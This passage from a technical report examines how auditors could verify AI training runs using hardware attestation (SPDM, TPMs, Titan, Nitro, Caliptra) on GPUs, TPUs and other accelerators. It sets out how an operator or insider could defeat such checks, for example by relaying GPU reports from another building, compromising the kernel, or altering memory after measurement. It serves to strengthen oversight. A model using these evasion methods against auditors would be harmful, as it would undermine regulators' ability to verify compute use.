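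### What works on which hardware

| Device | Signed evidence without confidential mode | Published reference values |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 (Ampere) | None documented | None documented |
| NVIDIA H100, H200 (Hopper) | Unclear | Yes, for confidential mode |
| NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs | Yes | Yes |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin GPUs | Yes | Yes |
| ConnectX-7, -8 and -9, BlueField-3, NVLink 6 switch chip | Yes | Yes |
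| GB200 switch tray | Yes, over SPDM and from a TPM | For the firmware, but only part of the TPM evidence |
| AMD Instinct | None documented | None documented |

The evidence for the A100 entry is weak. A reply in *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, an NVIDIA forum thread from November 2024, describes SPDM on Ampere as "more of a proof-of-concept" for Hopper's confidential mode, and Hopper as the only generation that effectively supported attestation at the time. The thread predates Corelib, but NVIDIA has designed and tested Corelib for Blackwell, so nothing since suggests a change for the A100.

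NVIDIA's documentation leaves it unclear whether Hopper GPUs can attest with confidential computing off. NVIDIA's attestation software can collect GPU evidence through Corelib or through NVML, its general GPU management library. The *Introduction* to the command-line tool assigns NVML to confidential mode and Corelib to everything else. But NVIDIA's overview of the same software lists both as options outside confidential mode, without naming the GPU generations that qualify. NVIDIA's data center monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, supports Hopper but, according to NVIDIA, offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An operator with H100s should test whether a signed report is available before promising one to an auditor.

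On the two newer generations, Fleet Intelligence collects a signed report from each GPU daily or on demand and sends it to NVIDIA's remote attestation service. The service compares the measurements with reference files that NVIDIA generates when it builds the GPU's firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The command-line tool that collects evidence can also verify it locally and accept saved evidence from a file. An auditor could therefore repeat the check six months later if the developer kept the full reports and not just the results.

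This is fairly new software. NVIDIA released version 1.0.0 of its attestation kit in January 2026 and version 1.2.0 in March.

#### Network cards and switch trays

SPDM on the network cards doesn't depend on the GPU's confidential computing mode. NVIDIA supplies the cards' certificates and reference values. The reference values come as CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest) files, which are signed lists of the measurements that a particular firmware release should produce. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest*, the files for ConnectX-7 are on the same download page as the firmware. Most makers of server firmware publish nothing comparable.

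A GB200 switch tray combines SPDM with a TPM. Small security chips, which NVIDIA calls external roots of trust, measure the UEFI and the firmware of the management controller, a programmable chip and the NVLink switches. According to NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements*, each security chip returns 64 measurements, some unused or specific to one device. The tray also has an ordinary CPU that runs a Linux-based operating system, and a TPM records how it started.

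To check the SPDM measurements, the verifier needs the right reference file for each component. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* explains that the files are organized by the tray's three update packages. The package for the management controller always includes firmware for the programmable chip, so updating only one of the two may cause a mismatch. Each component stores two copies of its firmware, and the measurements match the reference file only if both copies are identical. A tray in the middle of an update can therefore fail the check without any tampering.

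The TPM quote is less useful. The verifier can't get it through the management controller and has to request it from the tray's CPU over another network connection. NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025) lists reference values only for PCRs 0 and 7, so an auditor would have to take the expected value for the bootloaders in PCR 4 from a tray that somebody trusts. This has the same weakness as trust on first use.

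#### AMD Instinct

AMD does not appear to have published instructions for obtaining signed SPDM measurements from an Instinct GPU, though the GPU may support them. Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation* shows that another AMD product, the Alveo MA35D video accelerator, can report firmware measurements through a management controller. But the document does not list GET_CERTIFICATE or CHALLENGE among the commands, so a verifier would need another way to establish the device's identity. An operator with Instinct GPUs should ask AMD for the supported commands, the certificate chain and the reference values, and confirm all three on a real machine.

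### SPDM in the Linux kernel

Corelib works only with NVIDIA's GPUs. A general implementation in the Linux kernel would let a verifier use the same interface for cards from any maker, but developers were still reviewing one in mid-2026.

The work has taken several years. A proposal from 2023, *[PATCH 00/12] PCI device authentication*, argues that the SPDM code has to be in the kernel because a device must authenticate again when the server wakes from sleep, before ordinary programs are running. Developers then merged a separate framework, PCI/TSM, which attaches devices to protected virtual machines. Linux Plumbers Conference's *PCI Device Authentication and Encryption* reports that this framework was in Linux 6.19 but didn't yet support device authentication.

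In May 2026, Francis (2026), in *[PATCH 09/18] PCI/CMA*, proposed adding authentication to that framework. CMA, or Component Measurement and Authentication, is the PCIe standard's version of SPDM. *[PATCH 00/18] lib*, the cover letter for these patches, leaves checking the certificate chain to programs outside the kernel. That suits a remote audit, where the auditor's own verifier should do this. The patches cover only PCIe, and MCTP would need additional code.

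A revised set followed on 23 June 2026, with a change that is important for clusters without confidential computing. Francis (2026), in *[PATCH v2 11/21] PCI/TSM*, extends the framework to devices that support authentication but may lack the features for protected virtual machines or link encryption. Even if the kernel adopts this change, an A100 will gain nothing unless its firmware can answer SPDM requests.

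### One measurement report, entry by entry

NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* documents every entry in the report from a ConnectX-8 network card. The table covers the newest version and omits the unused entries.

| Entry | Contents | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version of the report's format | How to read the rest |
| 2, 11 | Hashes of the security processor's firmware and the main network firmware | Whether the card runs a known release |
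| 3–6 | Hashes of firmware settings from NVIDIA and the server maker | Whether somebody changed those settings |
| 7–10 | Firmware version numbers and security version numbers | Whether the release is recent enough |
| 12, 13 | Hashes of the hardware configuration | Whether the configuration is a known one |
| 14 | Status of debug tokens | Whether somebody unlocked diagnostic functions |
| 15, 16 | The firmware hashes from the last two certificates | Whether the report and the certificates agree |
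| 17, 51 | Manufacturer and model numbers | What kind of card it is |
| 18 | Lowest security versions that the card accepts | Whether old, vulnerable firmware could return |
| 50 | Debug token details, including part of a unique device number | Which individual card it is |

Entry 14 can reveal that someone applied a debug token before the request. A debug token is a permission that unlocks special functions or firmware, and the card uses two bits for each type of token. One bit shows whether a token is active now, and the other shows whether anyone has applied one since the last reset. The reference file gives zero as the expected value for both. If an insider unlocks a card during run R and removes the token an hour later, the second bit will still be one until somebody resets the card.

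The report contains less than a kilobyte of measurements. It has no entry for the programs using the card, the data passing through it or the job the card is used for. A ConnectX-8 that carried gradients between GPUs for six weeks could produce the same measurements as one that sat idle. The random number and signature would differ only because the verifier sent a new request.

GPU reports have the same limitation. They identify the chip and its firmware, but not the GPU kernels it ran or the contents of its memory. If server 17 had Blackwell GPUs and the developer stopped training after 60% of the steps, the GPUs' measurements would not change.

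The "driver" measurements in a GPU report may not cover the driver's kernel module, which runs on the CPU. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a forum user describes loading a modified NVIDIA kernel module on a machine with a Hopper GPU and still passing verification. The reply suggests that the measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU's internal controllers. An auditor therefore still needs IMA to measure the kernel module. The user also asked how to reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, which an auditor would need to do to check NVIDIA's reference values independently.

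A failed check may have a harmless cause. NVIDIA reports that a permanent repair to a Hopper GPU's memory changes the GPU's measurements, and that drivers older than r550.127.05 treat the repaired GPU as a mismatch. An auditor who sees one failure among 512 GPUs should ask for the repair history before suspecting a modified chip.

### A genuine GPU in the wrong building

Suppose the developer repeats run R with confidential mode off, on 64 servers with eight Blackwell GPUs each. The auditor sends server 17 a fresh number for each of its GPUs. Software on server 17 forwards the numbers to eight GPUs in another building and returns their reports. The certificates, signatures and fresh numbers are correct, and the firmware matches NVIDIA's reference values. But the reports don't show whether the GPUs that produced them are in server 17.

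The *binding problem* is that the TPM and the GPU have different keys, and nothing in a standard quote or SPDM report connects them. Reference values can't connect them either, because they describe a firmware release and omit device-specific details such as serial numbers.

The reports still make it harder for the developer to declare GPUs that don't exist. If the auditor receives 512 reports with 512 different device keys, the developer must have had access to at least 512 genuine GPUs of the declared type. But the developer could have far more GPUs and declare only these.

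There are several ways to connect a device to its host, each with its own assumptions.

#### Collection by measured host software

A program on server 17 can request the GPU reports and extend their digests into the TPM before the next quote. The random number for each GPU should depend on the auditor's number and the TPM's attestation key:

GPU number = H(auditor's number ‖ TPM attestation key ‖ GPU position)

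A report that the program collected for server 17 then won't pass as one for server 18. The IMA log shows whether the approved program was present, and the quote shows that somebody recorded the reports on a machine with that TPM. But an insider with root access can still forward the requests to another building, either by changing the running kernel or by using a second program to collect the reports. This method works fairly well against an outside intruder and needs no new hardware beyond GPUs that support SPDM.

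#### The management controller's inventory

A management controller has its own connections to the server's components, so an insider who controls only the host's operating system can't easily alter the controller's inventory of them. HPE's *iLO and the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM)* shows a controller that lists a storage controller and two TPMs in a single collection, which therefore covers both kinds of evidence. However, the auditor has to trust the controller's firmware and know that the controller is in server 17. On NVIDIA's switch trays, one of the security chips measures the controller's firmware, which gives the auditor evidence about the firmware but not about the controller's location.

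#### Matching the certificate to the PCIe device

Every PCIe device reports numbers identifying its manufacturer and model to the host, and some also report a serial number. The PCIe standard requires an SPDM device's certificate to contain such details, and the proposed Linux code compares them with what the device reports. According to Wunner (2026), in *[PATCH v2 13/21] PCI/CMA*, a device can't use another device's certificate without also faking these details.

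The comparison protects a trustworthy host from an untrustworthy card. It is much less useful to an auditor who distrusts the host, because the host's own kernel makes the comparison and reports the result.

#### An inventory or certificate from the auditor

The auditor can visit the data center, run an SPDM exchange with each card while it is visibly installed in server 17, and write down its key. Later reports with the same key come from the same card. BlueField-3 and ConnectX-9 can also store a customer's certificate chains alongside NVIDIA's, so the auditor could issue each card a certificate that names its server. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-center hardware, has a specification for issuing such certificates, with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom.

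A certificate doesn't stop anyone from moving the card the next day. The operator controls the building, so the auditor would also need seals, cameras or unannounced visits. The auditor should record a card's permanent identity key where possible, because a DICE key that depends on the firmware changes when the firmware is updated.

#### An encrypted PCIe link

A stronger technical method is to encrypt the link between the CPU and the device. The two ends agree on keys through SPDM, and a GPU in another building wouldn't have the keys for server 17's link. If the CPU can attest that it set up the link with a particular device, the auditor doesn't have to rely on the host's administrators to identify the GPU.

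However, this normally requires hardware that the cluster lacks. The link setup in Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM* relies on Intel TDX. Intel describes how a GPU in confidential mode normally exchanges keys with a protected virtual machine, which ties the two together. Encrypted SPDM messages alone aren't enough, because they protect communication with the device but don't show which PCIe slot it occupies.

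| Method | What the auditor has to assume | Who could most easily defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured host software | Nobody changed the running kernel or redirected the requests | An insider with root access |
| Management controller | The controller's firmware is honest, and the controller is in the named server | An insider who administers the controller |
| PCIe identity match | The host's kernel makes the comparison honestly | An insider who can change the kernel |
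| Auditor's inventory | Nobody moved the cards after the inspection | The operator |
| Encrypted link | The CPU's protected functions are secure | An operator able to attack the CPU physically |

The first and fourth methods work well together for a Blackwell cluster with confidential mode off. The inspection establishes which keys belong in server 17, and the host software collects reports signed with those keys throughout the run. To mislead the auditor, the operator would have to move the GPUs and keep them reachable for every request, which is much harder than editing a log.

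The auditor should also request new reports after a device resets. Wunner (2026), in *[RFC v3 11/27] PCI/CMA*, notes that a conventional PCIe reset erases the state of the SPDM exchange, so the host has to authenticate the device again. A GPU can reset while its server keeps running, without changing the TPM's `resetCount`. With only daily reports, someone would have up to a day to reset a GPU, load different firmware and restore the original.

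None of these methods shows that a GPU in server 17 worked on run R. The GPU could be idle or running another job while undeclared GPUs train X, and its reports would be the same.

For the original run R, the auditor has even less evidence. The A100s can't supply a documented signed report, and many A100 servers have ConnectX-6 network cards, which are older than the models NVIDIA lists for SPDM. The driver can read each GPU's serial number, but a modified driver could return any number. On a visit, the auditor could compare those numbers with the labels on the cards, which would show that 512 A100s were in the building that day.

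## What can outsiders verify about TPUs, Trainium and other custom chips?

A developer that rents Google's TPUs can probably obtain signed evidence of how its own virtual machines started. Google also collects signed evidence about the physical hosts that run those machines, but its documentation describes no way for a customer to see that evidence or to request a signed report from a TPU. Amazon's Trainium customers face much the same limit.

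In this respect, custom chips resemble the A100s in run R. But NVIDIA doesn't operate the developer's servers, while a custom chip usually runs in its designer's own data center. The designer may then be the only party able to vouch for the chip, the host and the software, and it may also be training models there.

Suppose the developer repeats run R on 512 rented TPU7x chips. According to Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family*, each TPU7x virtual machine has four chips, so the run needs 128 virtual machines.

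### How a Titan chip starts a Google server

The root of trust in Google's servers is Titan, a security chip that Google designs. It sits between a processor and the flash memory that holds the processor's firmware. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes the start-up, which has five main steps:

1. Titan holds the processor in reset while it runs its own unchangeable boot code and tests its memory.
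2. The boot code checks the signature on Titan's firmware, mixes that firmware's identity into Titan's keys and loads it.
3. Titan's firmware checks the signature on the processor's firmware. The processor can't read its flash memory until this succeeds.
4. Titan releases the processor, which starts.
5. The processor's firmware can measure later boot stages and send the measurements to Titan.

Unlike an ordinary TPM, Titan reads the first firmware itself and can block it from running. Later measurements still depend on the firmware that supplies them, as with a TPM.

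A Titan chip can sit in front of a CPU, a management controller or a machine-learning accelerator. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company extended its security hardware to TPUs starting with the sixth generation, Trillium. Google also rents out the older v5p, so an auditor shouldn't assume every TPU has the same protection.

Each Titan chip gets its identity in an unstaffed factory room. The chip generates a secret, burns it into its fuses, and derives a key pair from it. Another Titan chip, called a Scribe, signs a record containing the new chip's public key, and the record goes into a Google database. When a server joins Google's network, Google looks up the server's Titan key in that database.

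Titan gives Google a sound way to recognize its own hardware. An auditor can check an ordinary TPM's certificate against the manufacturer's root certificate, but Google describes no public equivalent for Titan. An auditor with a signed Titan report would therefore have to ask Google whether the signing key was genuine.

### What Google checks before it assigns work

Many of Google's machines have several roots of trust, such as one for the main CPU and another for a network card. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines*, last updated in May 2024, explains how the company checks them together.

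Google writes a signed policy for each machine that lists every root of trust's hardware identity, expected firmware, expected measurements and physical location in the machine. Before a job starts, the scheduler sends fresh numbers to all the roots of trust and compares their signed replies with the policy.

A machine that passes receives short-lived credentials for the job. One that fails gets no customer work, and Google's repair system tries to reinstall its software. Most failures come from faulty software releases, so Google automatically stops a release if failures rise.

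The policy also addresses the binding problem. Google updates its hardware model whenever someone replaces a part, so it knows which network card belongs in which server. An auditor of a Blackwell cluster would have to visit the building to compile a similar list. However, Google writes both the list and the policy, so if it were dishonest, it could sign a policy that accepts different hardware or a modified kernel.

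Google adds a second check by encrypting each machine's network credentials. In its boot-integrity documentation, Google Cloud gives the example of a fleet moving from a vulnerable kernel A to a corrected kernel B. Google issues new credentials that Titan will decrypt only if kernel B has started, and revokes the old ones. A machine that still runs kernel A can't communicate with the rest of the fleet. Machines don't need to read each other's boot logs, because a machine's ability to use the new credentials implies an approved start-up.

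Both checks work well against an outside intruder, and they make it hard for a single insider to run unapproved software. They do little to protect a relying party who distrusts Google, because Google decides which software is approved.

### What a TPU customer can obtain

TPU virtual machines run on Compute Engine, Google's virtual machine rental service. Compute Engine turns on a virtual TPM and integrity monitoring by default, according to Google Cloud's *Modifying Shielded VM options on a VM instance*. These defaults probably apply to TPU machines, since Google Cloud's *TPU resources in Compute Engine* describes them as ordinary Compute Engine instances with direct access to the TPU chips. But neither that page nor the list of TPU machine types mentions virtual TPMs.

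Another hint is that the older interface for renting TPUs has a Secure Boot setting, which Google Cloud groups under "Shielded Instance" options. Google no longer actively develops that interface, and it doesn't support TPU7x, so the developer should test one TPU7x machine before promising quotes from all 128.

Google Cloud documents a command, `get-shielded-identity`, that returns the public keys of a machine's virtual TPM. If these include a signing key, the developer can request a quote from inside the machine and check its signature.

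The auditor should run the command too, because Google's response takes the place of a TPM manufacturer's certificate, and a developer who only forwards the response could substitute a key from another machine. To run the command, the auditor needs a particular permission on the developer's account.

If the test succeeds, the developer can use the recording protocol with 128 virtual TPMs instead of physical ones. TPU customers have root access to their virtual machines, so they can install IMA policies and the software that hashes checkpoints. They can also tamper with both, as they could on their own servers.

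Integrity monitoring is weaker evidence than a quote. It compares each start-up with a saved baseline, and Google Cloud's *Shielded VM overview* says a customer can replace the baseline with the measurements from the latest start-up. The developer could therefore start a modified kernel, update the baseline and pass every later check. An auditor should ask for the quotes and event logs and ignore the pass or fail result.

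| Part of the system | What Google can check | What a customer or auditor can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Physical host's firmware and kernel | Measurements from Titan and other roots of trust | No documented evidence |
| TPU | Measurements, on machines where a root of trust covers the TPU | No documented evidence |
| Customer's virtual machine | Start-up measurements | A virtual TPM quote, if TPU machines support it |

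The last row depends on trusting Google's hypervisor. This is often acceptable for a rented cluster, because Google has no obvious reason to help a customer deceive a regulator.

Google sells confidential computing, but apparently not for TPUs. In June 2026, *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) described new confidential services that use AMD and Intel CPUs and NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, but did not mention a TPU version. A customer who needs signed evidence from the accelerator would have to rent NVIDIA's chips from Google.

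### What Private AI Compute attests

Google runs TPUs in a protected environment for its Private AI Compute service, introduced in November 2025, which lets phones send sensitive requests to Gemini models in the cloud. The service's CPU servers use confidential virtual machines, and its TPU hosts use what Google calls a hardened TPU platform. Google considers this platform's protection comparable to a typical confidential environment's. Nobody can open a command shell on the TPU hosts, and only software that has passed attestation can run on them.

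A security company, NCC Group, reviewed the system for Google. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, explain how a phone comes to trust the service:

1. The phone encrypts its data for a public key that comes with its software. Google's key storage service, Keystore, holds the private key.
2. A front-end server asks Keystore to use that key. Keystore agrees only if the server has a token from Borg Prime, the central system that manages jobs in Google's network.
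3. Borg Prime issues the token after it checks the server's attestation evidence.
4. The front-end server passes the request to other servers, which prove their identity to each other with tokens from Borg Prime.

The phone therefore never checks the measurements of the TPU host that processes its request. It relies on the front-end server, which relies on Borg Prime. Google calls the host attestation "internal-facing". This attestation covers everything from the first replaceable code to the operating system, and Google compares the results with its internal reference values.

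Anderson and colleagues conclude that the system strongly protects users from malicious insiders. User data could still reach outsiders if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". For example, Borg Prime could issue a false token to a modified front-end server that copies every request. They consider this risk unavoidable, because a practical AI service has to process unencrypted data and the hardware's designer could always build in a way to extract it.

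That argument is about secrecy, and only part of it applies to training records. Google could also issue valid credentials to a host that runs different training code than the record states. But the designer's power to produce a false record is easier to limit, because other people can sometimes repeat the computation on another company's hardware, while nobody can undo a leak of private data.

Private AI Compute handles inference, so it produces no training records, but it shows that Google can already attest the software on TPU hosts. To support run R, Google would have to offer a similar environment to training customers and let an auditor request the evidence.

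### Amazon's Nitro System and Trainium

Amazon's EC2 service rents out virtual machines, some with Trainium, its training chip. EC2 runs on the Nitro System, which has separate cards for networking, storage and management, a security chip on the motherboard that protects the server's firmware, and a small hypervisor that divides the server among customers. Amazon itself checks and updates this layer.

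Customers can get evidence about their own virtual machines from NitroTPM, a virtual TPM that the Nitro System provides. EC2 instance attestation packages the TPM's register values in a signed document. The virtual machine can include a fresh number in its request for the document. The signature's certificate chain leads to a root certificate that Amazon publishes.

Reference values are easier to obtain here than on most servers, because Amazon provides tools that calculate the expected register values when the developer builds a machine image. An auditor can inspect the image and repeat the calculation instead of relying on values recorded when a machine first starts.

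The signed document describes the virtual machine's start-up and has no field for an accelerator's firmware or identity. If the developer moved run R to Trainium, the document could show which machine image started, but not which Trainium chips were used or what firmware they ran. This fits elsiejang1's finding that AWS attests the platform around the chip. NitroTPM support varies by machine type, so the developer should request a document from the exact Trainium machine it plans to use.

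The auditor has to trust Amazon's hypervisor, certificates and staff. A Google virtual TPM requires about as much trust for a customer's training run.

### Microsoft's hosts and Maia

Microsoft runs its own accelerator, Maia, in its Azure cloud, where the Host Attestation Service checks the physical servers. According to Microsoft, a host proves its configuration with its TPM boot log, and the service supplies credentials that work only with particular PCR values. Like Google's sealed credentials, they become unusable if the host starts different software.

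Microsoft runs this check to protect Azure from compromised hosts. The boot log records what the host's CPU started, but an accelerator has its own processors and firmware. To verify a Maia chip, an auditor would need the chip's own signed report, certificate chain and reference values, as with a GPU.

For a relying party that trusts Microsoft, a passed host check therefore supports the claim about boot state but not the claim about accelerator identity.

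### Caliptra, from reset to signed report

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip designers can build into their processors. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project. A common design could eventually give verifiers similar evidence from different companies' chips.

Caliptra is a small, separate processor within the larger chip. When the chip starts, it works roughly as follows:

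1. **Immutable boot code.** Caliptra runs code that the manufacturer fixed in the silicon. This code has access to a secret unique to the chip and derives the chip's identity key from it.
2. **Measurement of Caliptra's own firmware.** The boot code checks the signature on the first replaceable firmware and hashes it.
3. **Layered keys.** As in other DICE designs, the boot code uses the hash to derive the next key and certifies that key. The first firmware stage then does the same for Caliptra's runtime firmware.
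4. **Measurement of the rest of the chip.** Caliptra records digests of the firmware that the chip's other processors will run.
5. **Signed evidence.** A verifier sends a fresh number. Caliptra returns the measurements with a signature and the certificates for its keys.

Suppose an intruder replaces the firmware that manages an accelerator's memory. Caliptra's own keys stay the same, but the digest from step 4 changes, so the verifier sees a mismatch.

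Caliptra's main advantage over a separate TPM is that it sits inside the chip. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* notes that an attacker can bypass an external root of trust by tampering with the bus that carries the firmware. With Caliptra, the attacker would have to attack the silicon itself.

In that document, last updated in September 2024, Google describes Caliptra as a way to build trust in the firmware of CPUs, GPUs and TPUs. The section on Caliptra doesn't name a chip model, so an auditor of run R can't conclude from it that TPU7x contains Caliptra, let alone that a customer can request a Caliptra report from the chip.

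Even a definite announcement that a chip includes Caliptra would show only that the chip can produce evidence. In a rented machine, the hypervisor or management controller normally controls which requests reach the chip's security functions. Outsiders could verify the evidence only if the cloud company let outside requests through and someone published the certificates and firmware digests. Before choosing a platform, the developer should ask for a sample report and have the auditor verify it.

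Like GPU reports, Caliptra's measurements stop at firmware, so they can't support the claim about computation.

### When the operator issues its own evidence

What outsiders can verify depends largely on how the parties divide the work. The table compares two ways of training on TPUs to a service in which Apple runs its software on Google's machines.

| Role | Google trains a model on its own TPUs | A developer rents TPUs from Google | Apple uses Google Cloud |
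|---|---|---|---|
| Designs the accelerator | Google | Google | NVIDIA |
| Runs the machines | Google | Google | Google |
| Certifies the hardware keys | Google | Google | Intel and NVIDIA, with Google for Titan |
| Approves the software | Google | Google for the host, the developer for the virtual machine | Apple |

If Google trains the model, every signature in the record depends on the company under examination. An auditor can check that the signatures and digests agree with each other, but a determined operator could make a false record just as consistent. The evidence is still useful for catching intruders and careless staff. Producing a false record would also involve several Google departments, which would make the falsification harder to keep secret.

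A developer who rents TPUs can more easily convince an auditor, because Google has much less to gain from a false record and the developer would need Google's help to forge evidence about the host. But cloud companies and their customers aren't always independent. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, which uses both companies' chips. A regulator might want to know about such ties before treating the cloud company as a neutral party.

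Apple's arrangement separates the roles further. Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute, its service for processing requests from its devices, to Google's data centers. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple's devices will trust only software that Apple has approved, wherever it runs. Apple also plans to publish all the binaries and give researchers access to live machines. Lugani and Narjala list the hardware as Intel CPUs with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan chips.

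Google can't secretly approve a modified program in this arrangement, because Apple's devices would reject it. For a training record, the auditor could take Apple's role and approve the training software before the run. This would work on rented TPUs only if Google also supplied evidence that the approved software was running.

Google's Confidential Space, a service for joint work on private data, now also lets customers use Intel's attestation service as the verifier, so that Google doesn't judge the evidence from its own machines. But an outside verifier still needs evidence to check, and no comparable service appears to exist for TPU hosts.

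### What open designs, audits and published digests change

Google, Apple and others have published designs and software digests and paid for outside reviews to make their systems easier to trust. Each measure would help an auditor of the TPU version of run R with a different problem.

**Open designs** let outsiders look for flaws. Titan draws on OpenTitan, an open-source chip design, and Caliptra's design is also public, so researchers can study how these designs protect keys, which they can't do with a closed chip. But a published design doesn't show whether the chip in a particular host matches it. Someone would have to examine finished chips to check, and the company would still control the keys that sign the firmware.

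Google Cloud has also worked with Apple on an open-source version of the software that runs on the physical hosts. Such a version would be valuable for rented TPUs, where the hypervisor is the main component the customer has to take on trust.

Outside auditors can examine parts of the system that the public can't see. NCC Group's ten consultants spent 100 person-days on Private AI Compute and reported 11 findings, none above medium risk. One observation is a good warning for anyone who writes a verifier. A function in the session software checks the details of each successful attestation, but if there are none, it reports success. The consultants didn't expect this to happen in normal use, but they recommended that the function fail in that case.

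The review also shows how much an auditor may have to rely on the company. The consultants had no permission to inspect crash records, so Google showed them over a shared screen that three crashed programs produced no memory dumps. They only lightly reviewed more than 370 connections to other Google services. The part of the system based on AMD's confidential computing was outside their scope.

An audit also describes a system at a single point in time. Google could change the software afterward, and users would need continuing evidence to notice.

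Published digests can provide part of that evidence. Google puts the digests of Private AI Compute's server programs in a public ledger before those programs handle requests. An outsider with attestation evidence from the machine could detect if Google later ran a program that wasn't in the ledger, but outsiders currently don't have that attestation evidence. Anderson and colleagues found that only Google and auditors it gives internal access can check whether someone has compromised the system.

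They also found gaps in the checking procedure, which was still under development. The instructions didn't explain how to confirm that the keys behind the digests were the right ones, so a malicious key could have passed. Some programs may depend on configuration files that the ledger doesn't track. For run R, a similar gap could leave out configuration C, which would let the developer change the learning rate or the number of steps without changing any published digest.

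A digest is also of limited use if nobody can connect it to readable source code. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* explains that this requires reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. The post says neither Apple nor Meta had fully achieved this for its private AI cloud. Without reproducible builds, an auditor can confirm that two machines ran the same program but has to trust the company's description of what the program does.

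Google plans to let outside experts inspect attestation evidence from Private AI Compute and compare it with the approved programs. If Google extended this to rented TPUs, an auditor of run R could request fresh evidence from the physical hosts behind all 128 virtual machines. That would greatly strengthen the claim about boot state, but the auditor would still rely on Google to certify the Titan keys.

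## Which changes to a training run leave the host's measurements unchanged?

At least eight kinds of change can make the record of run R false while every quote from server 17 still passes verification. They have different causes, so a defence against one may not work against another. The operator can make all eight, so the table lists the least powerful adversary who could normally make each one.

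| Cause | Least powerful adversary | Claims it defeats | Known defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing measures an input | Insider | Declared inputs | Have the job record the input, and require a full set of log entries |
| Memory changes after measurement | Intruder with root access | Host code | Limit access to other programs' memory, and measure fixed code again |
| A compromised kernel still reports | Intruder who finds an unpatched flaw | Host code, declared inputs, checkpoint origin | Security updates, and monitoring from outside the host |
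| Firmware is outside the measured set | Intruder on the management network | Host code, computation performed | DMA protection, and separate evidence from each device |
| Code and data are on the accelerator | Insider | Computation performed | Repeat part of the training |
| Somebody has physical access to the TPM | Operator | Machine identity, boot state | TPMs integrated with the CPU, seals and inspections |
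| The operator chooses the reference values | Operator | Boot state, host code | Values from a party with no stake in the result |
| The record leaves out machines or runs | Operator | Accelerator identity, completeness | Evidence from outside the declared servers |

### Inputs that nothing measures

Replaying an event log exposes a deleted entry only if the TPM received that entry's digest. In the toy example, a log without the kernel's digest replays to 12 instead of 81. But if the bootloader never measures the kernel, the register also holds 12, so the log matches the quote.

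*TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) compared event logs with the commands that Linux systems send to a TPM. Lacko and Švenda ran each system in a virtual machine, recorded every command it sent to a software TPM, and started each version 1,000 times. The commands matched the logs. However, they warn that their method can't detect a component that the system never measured, because there is no command to record.

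They also found that IMA and some systemd services keep their entries in separate files. An auditor who collects only the firmware's log can't reproduce PCR 10, and sometimes can't reproduce PCR 11 or 15. The resulting false alarm is annoying but safe, whereas missing measurements are more worrying. A Fedora 43 system with a combined boot file had no entry for the kernel's command line in PCR 12 or for the file systems in PCR 15, although the documentation suggested both. Before run R, the auditor should therefore start one test server, list its entries and write a policy that requires each of them.

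*TPM-Attest* (Gedela and Yaswanth, 2026) uses a cruder rule to check online gamers' Linux computers. It rejects any IMA log with fewer than 500 entries, which catches a player who turned measurement off but not one who exempted a single file.

IMA doesn't record inputs that aren't files, such as command-line arguments and data that arrives over the network. The job can add them to its start statement, but the auditor then has to trust the job to report them correctly.

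### Memory that changes after measurement

IMA adds no entry to its log when someone alters a program's memory after IMA has hashed the program's file. When Gedela and Yaswanth tested six attacks on a demonstration game, their server blocked four and missed the two that changed the game's memory after launch. In a separate test of 500 scripted sessions with replaced programs, edited logs, replayed reports or software TPMs, the server rejected every report.

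The designers ran these tests themselves on one desktop computer, so a perfect score against their own scripts is weak evidence. The two misses are stronger evidence because they follow from how IMA works, and the designers had predicted both.

An attacker has much more time during a training run than during a game. Intel notes that TPM measurements, except for some of IMA's, update only when the machine restarts.

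One defence is to repeat the measurement, as *PDRIMA* (2025) does. This design for the protected area of ARM processors hashes running components at set intervals and compares the results with the first measurement. It covers only static segments, the parts of a program that should never change. These include the Python interpreter's machine code but not the weights, the optimizer's state or the queue of training examples, which change at every step, so no one can supply a reference digest for them.

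Another defence restricts which programs can write to another program's memory. Gedela and Yaswanth expect Linux's lockdown mode, which limits what even root can do, to give partial protection against one of the two attacks they missed.

### A compromised kernel that still reports

IMA is part of the Linux kernel, so whoever controls the running kernel controls what IMA reports. Suppose an intruder uses an unpatched flaw to take over a server's kernel in the second week of training. The boot registers still identify the approved kernel, and nobody can remove the log entries from the first week. But the kernel can now leave out new entries, or send the TPM the digest of an approved file when a different one runs.

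The training job's own statements also can no longer be trusted, because the job depends on the kernel to read files and reach the TPM. From that point, the evidence no longer supports the claims about host code, declared inputs or checkpoint origin.

The auditor can at least check whether the kernel had known vulnerabilities, because the boot log records its version. A published flaw in that version would be a warning, but it wouldn't prove that anyone exploited it. The developer can reduce the risk by installing security updates, which requires a restart and a new set of reference values.

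Monitoring from outside the host is a further defence. NVIDIA says security software on its BlueField DPUs keeps working if the host is compromised, and that attackers can't tamper with it from the host. Relying on this monitoring means trusting the DPU instead, and an insider who administers both the host and the DPU could defeat both.

### Firmware outside the measured set

Management controllers, DPUs, network cards and disks run their own firmware, much of which is not recorded in the host's boot registers. The Trusted Computing Group classes a management controller as a "Non-Host Platform", a separate environment within the server, and says such a platform must not prevent the server's true state from being measured and reported. This is a rule for manufacturers, and a TPM quote from server 17 doesn't show whether its controller complies.

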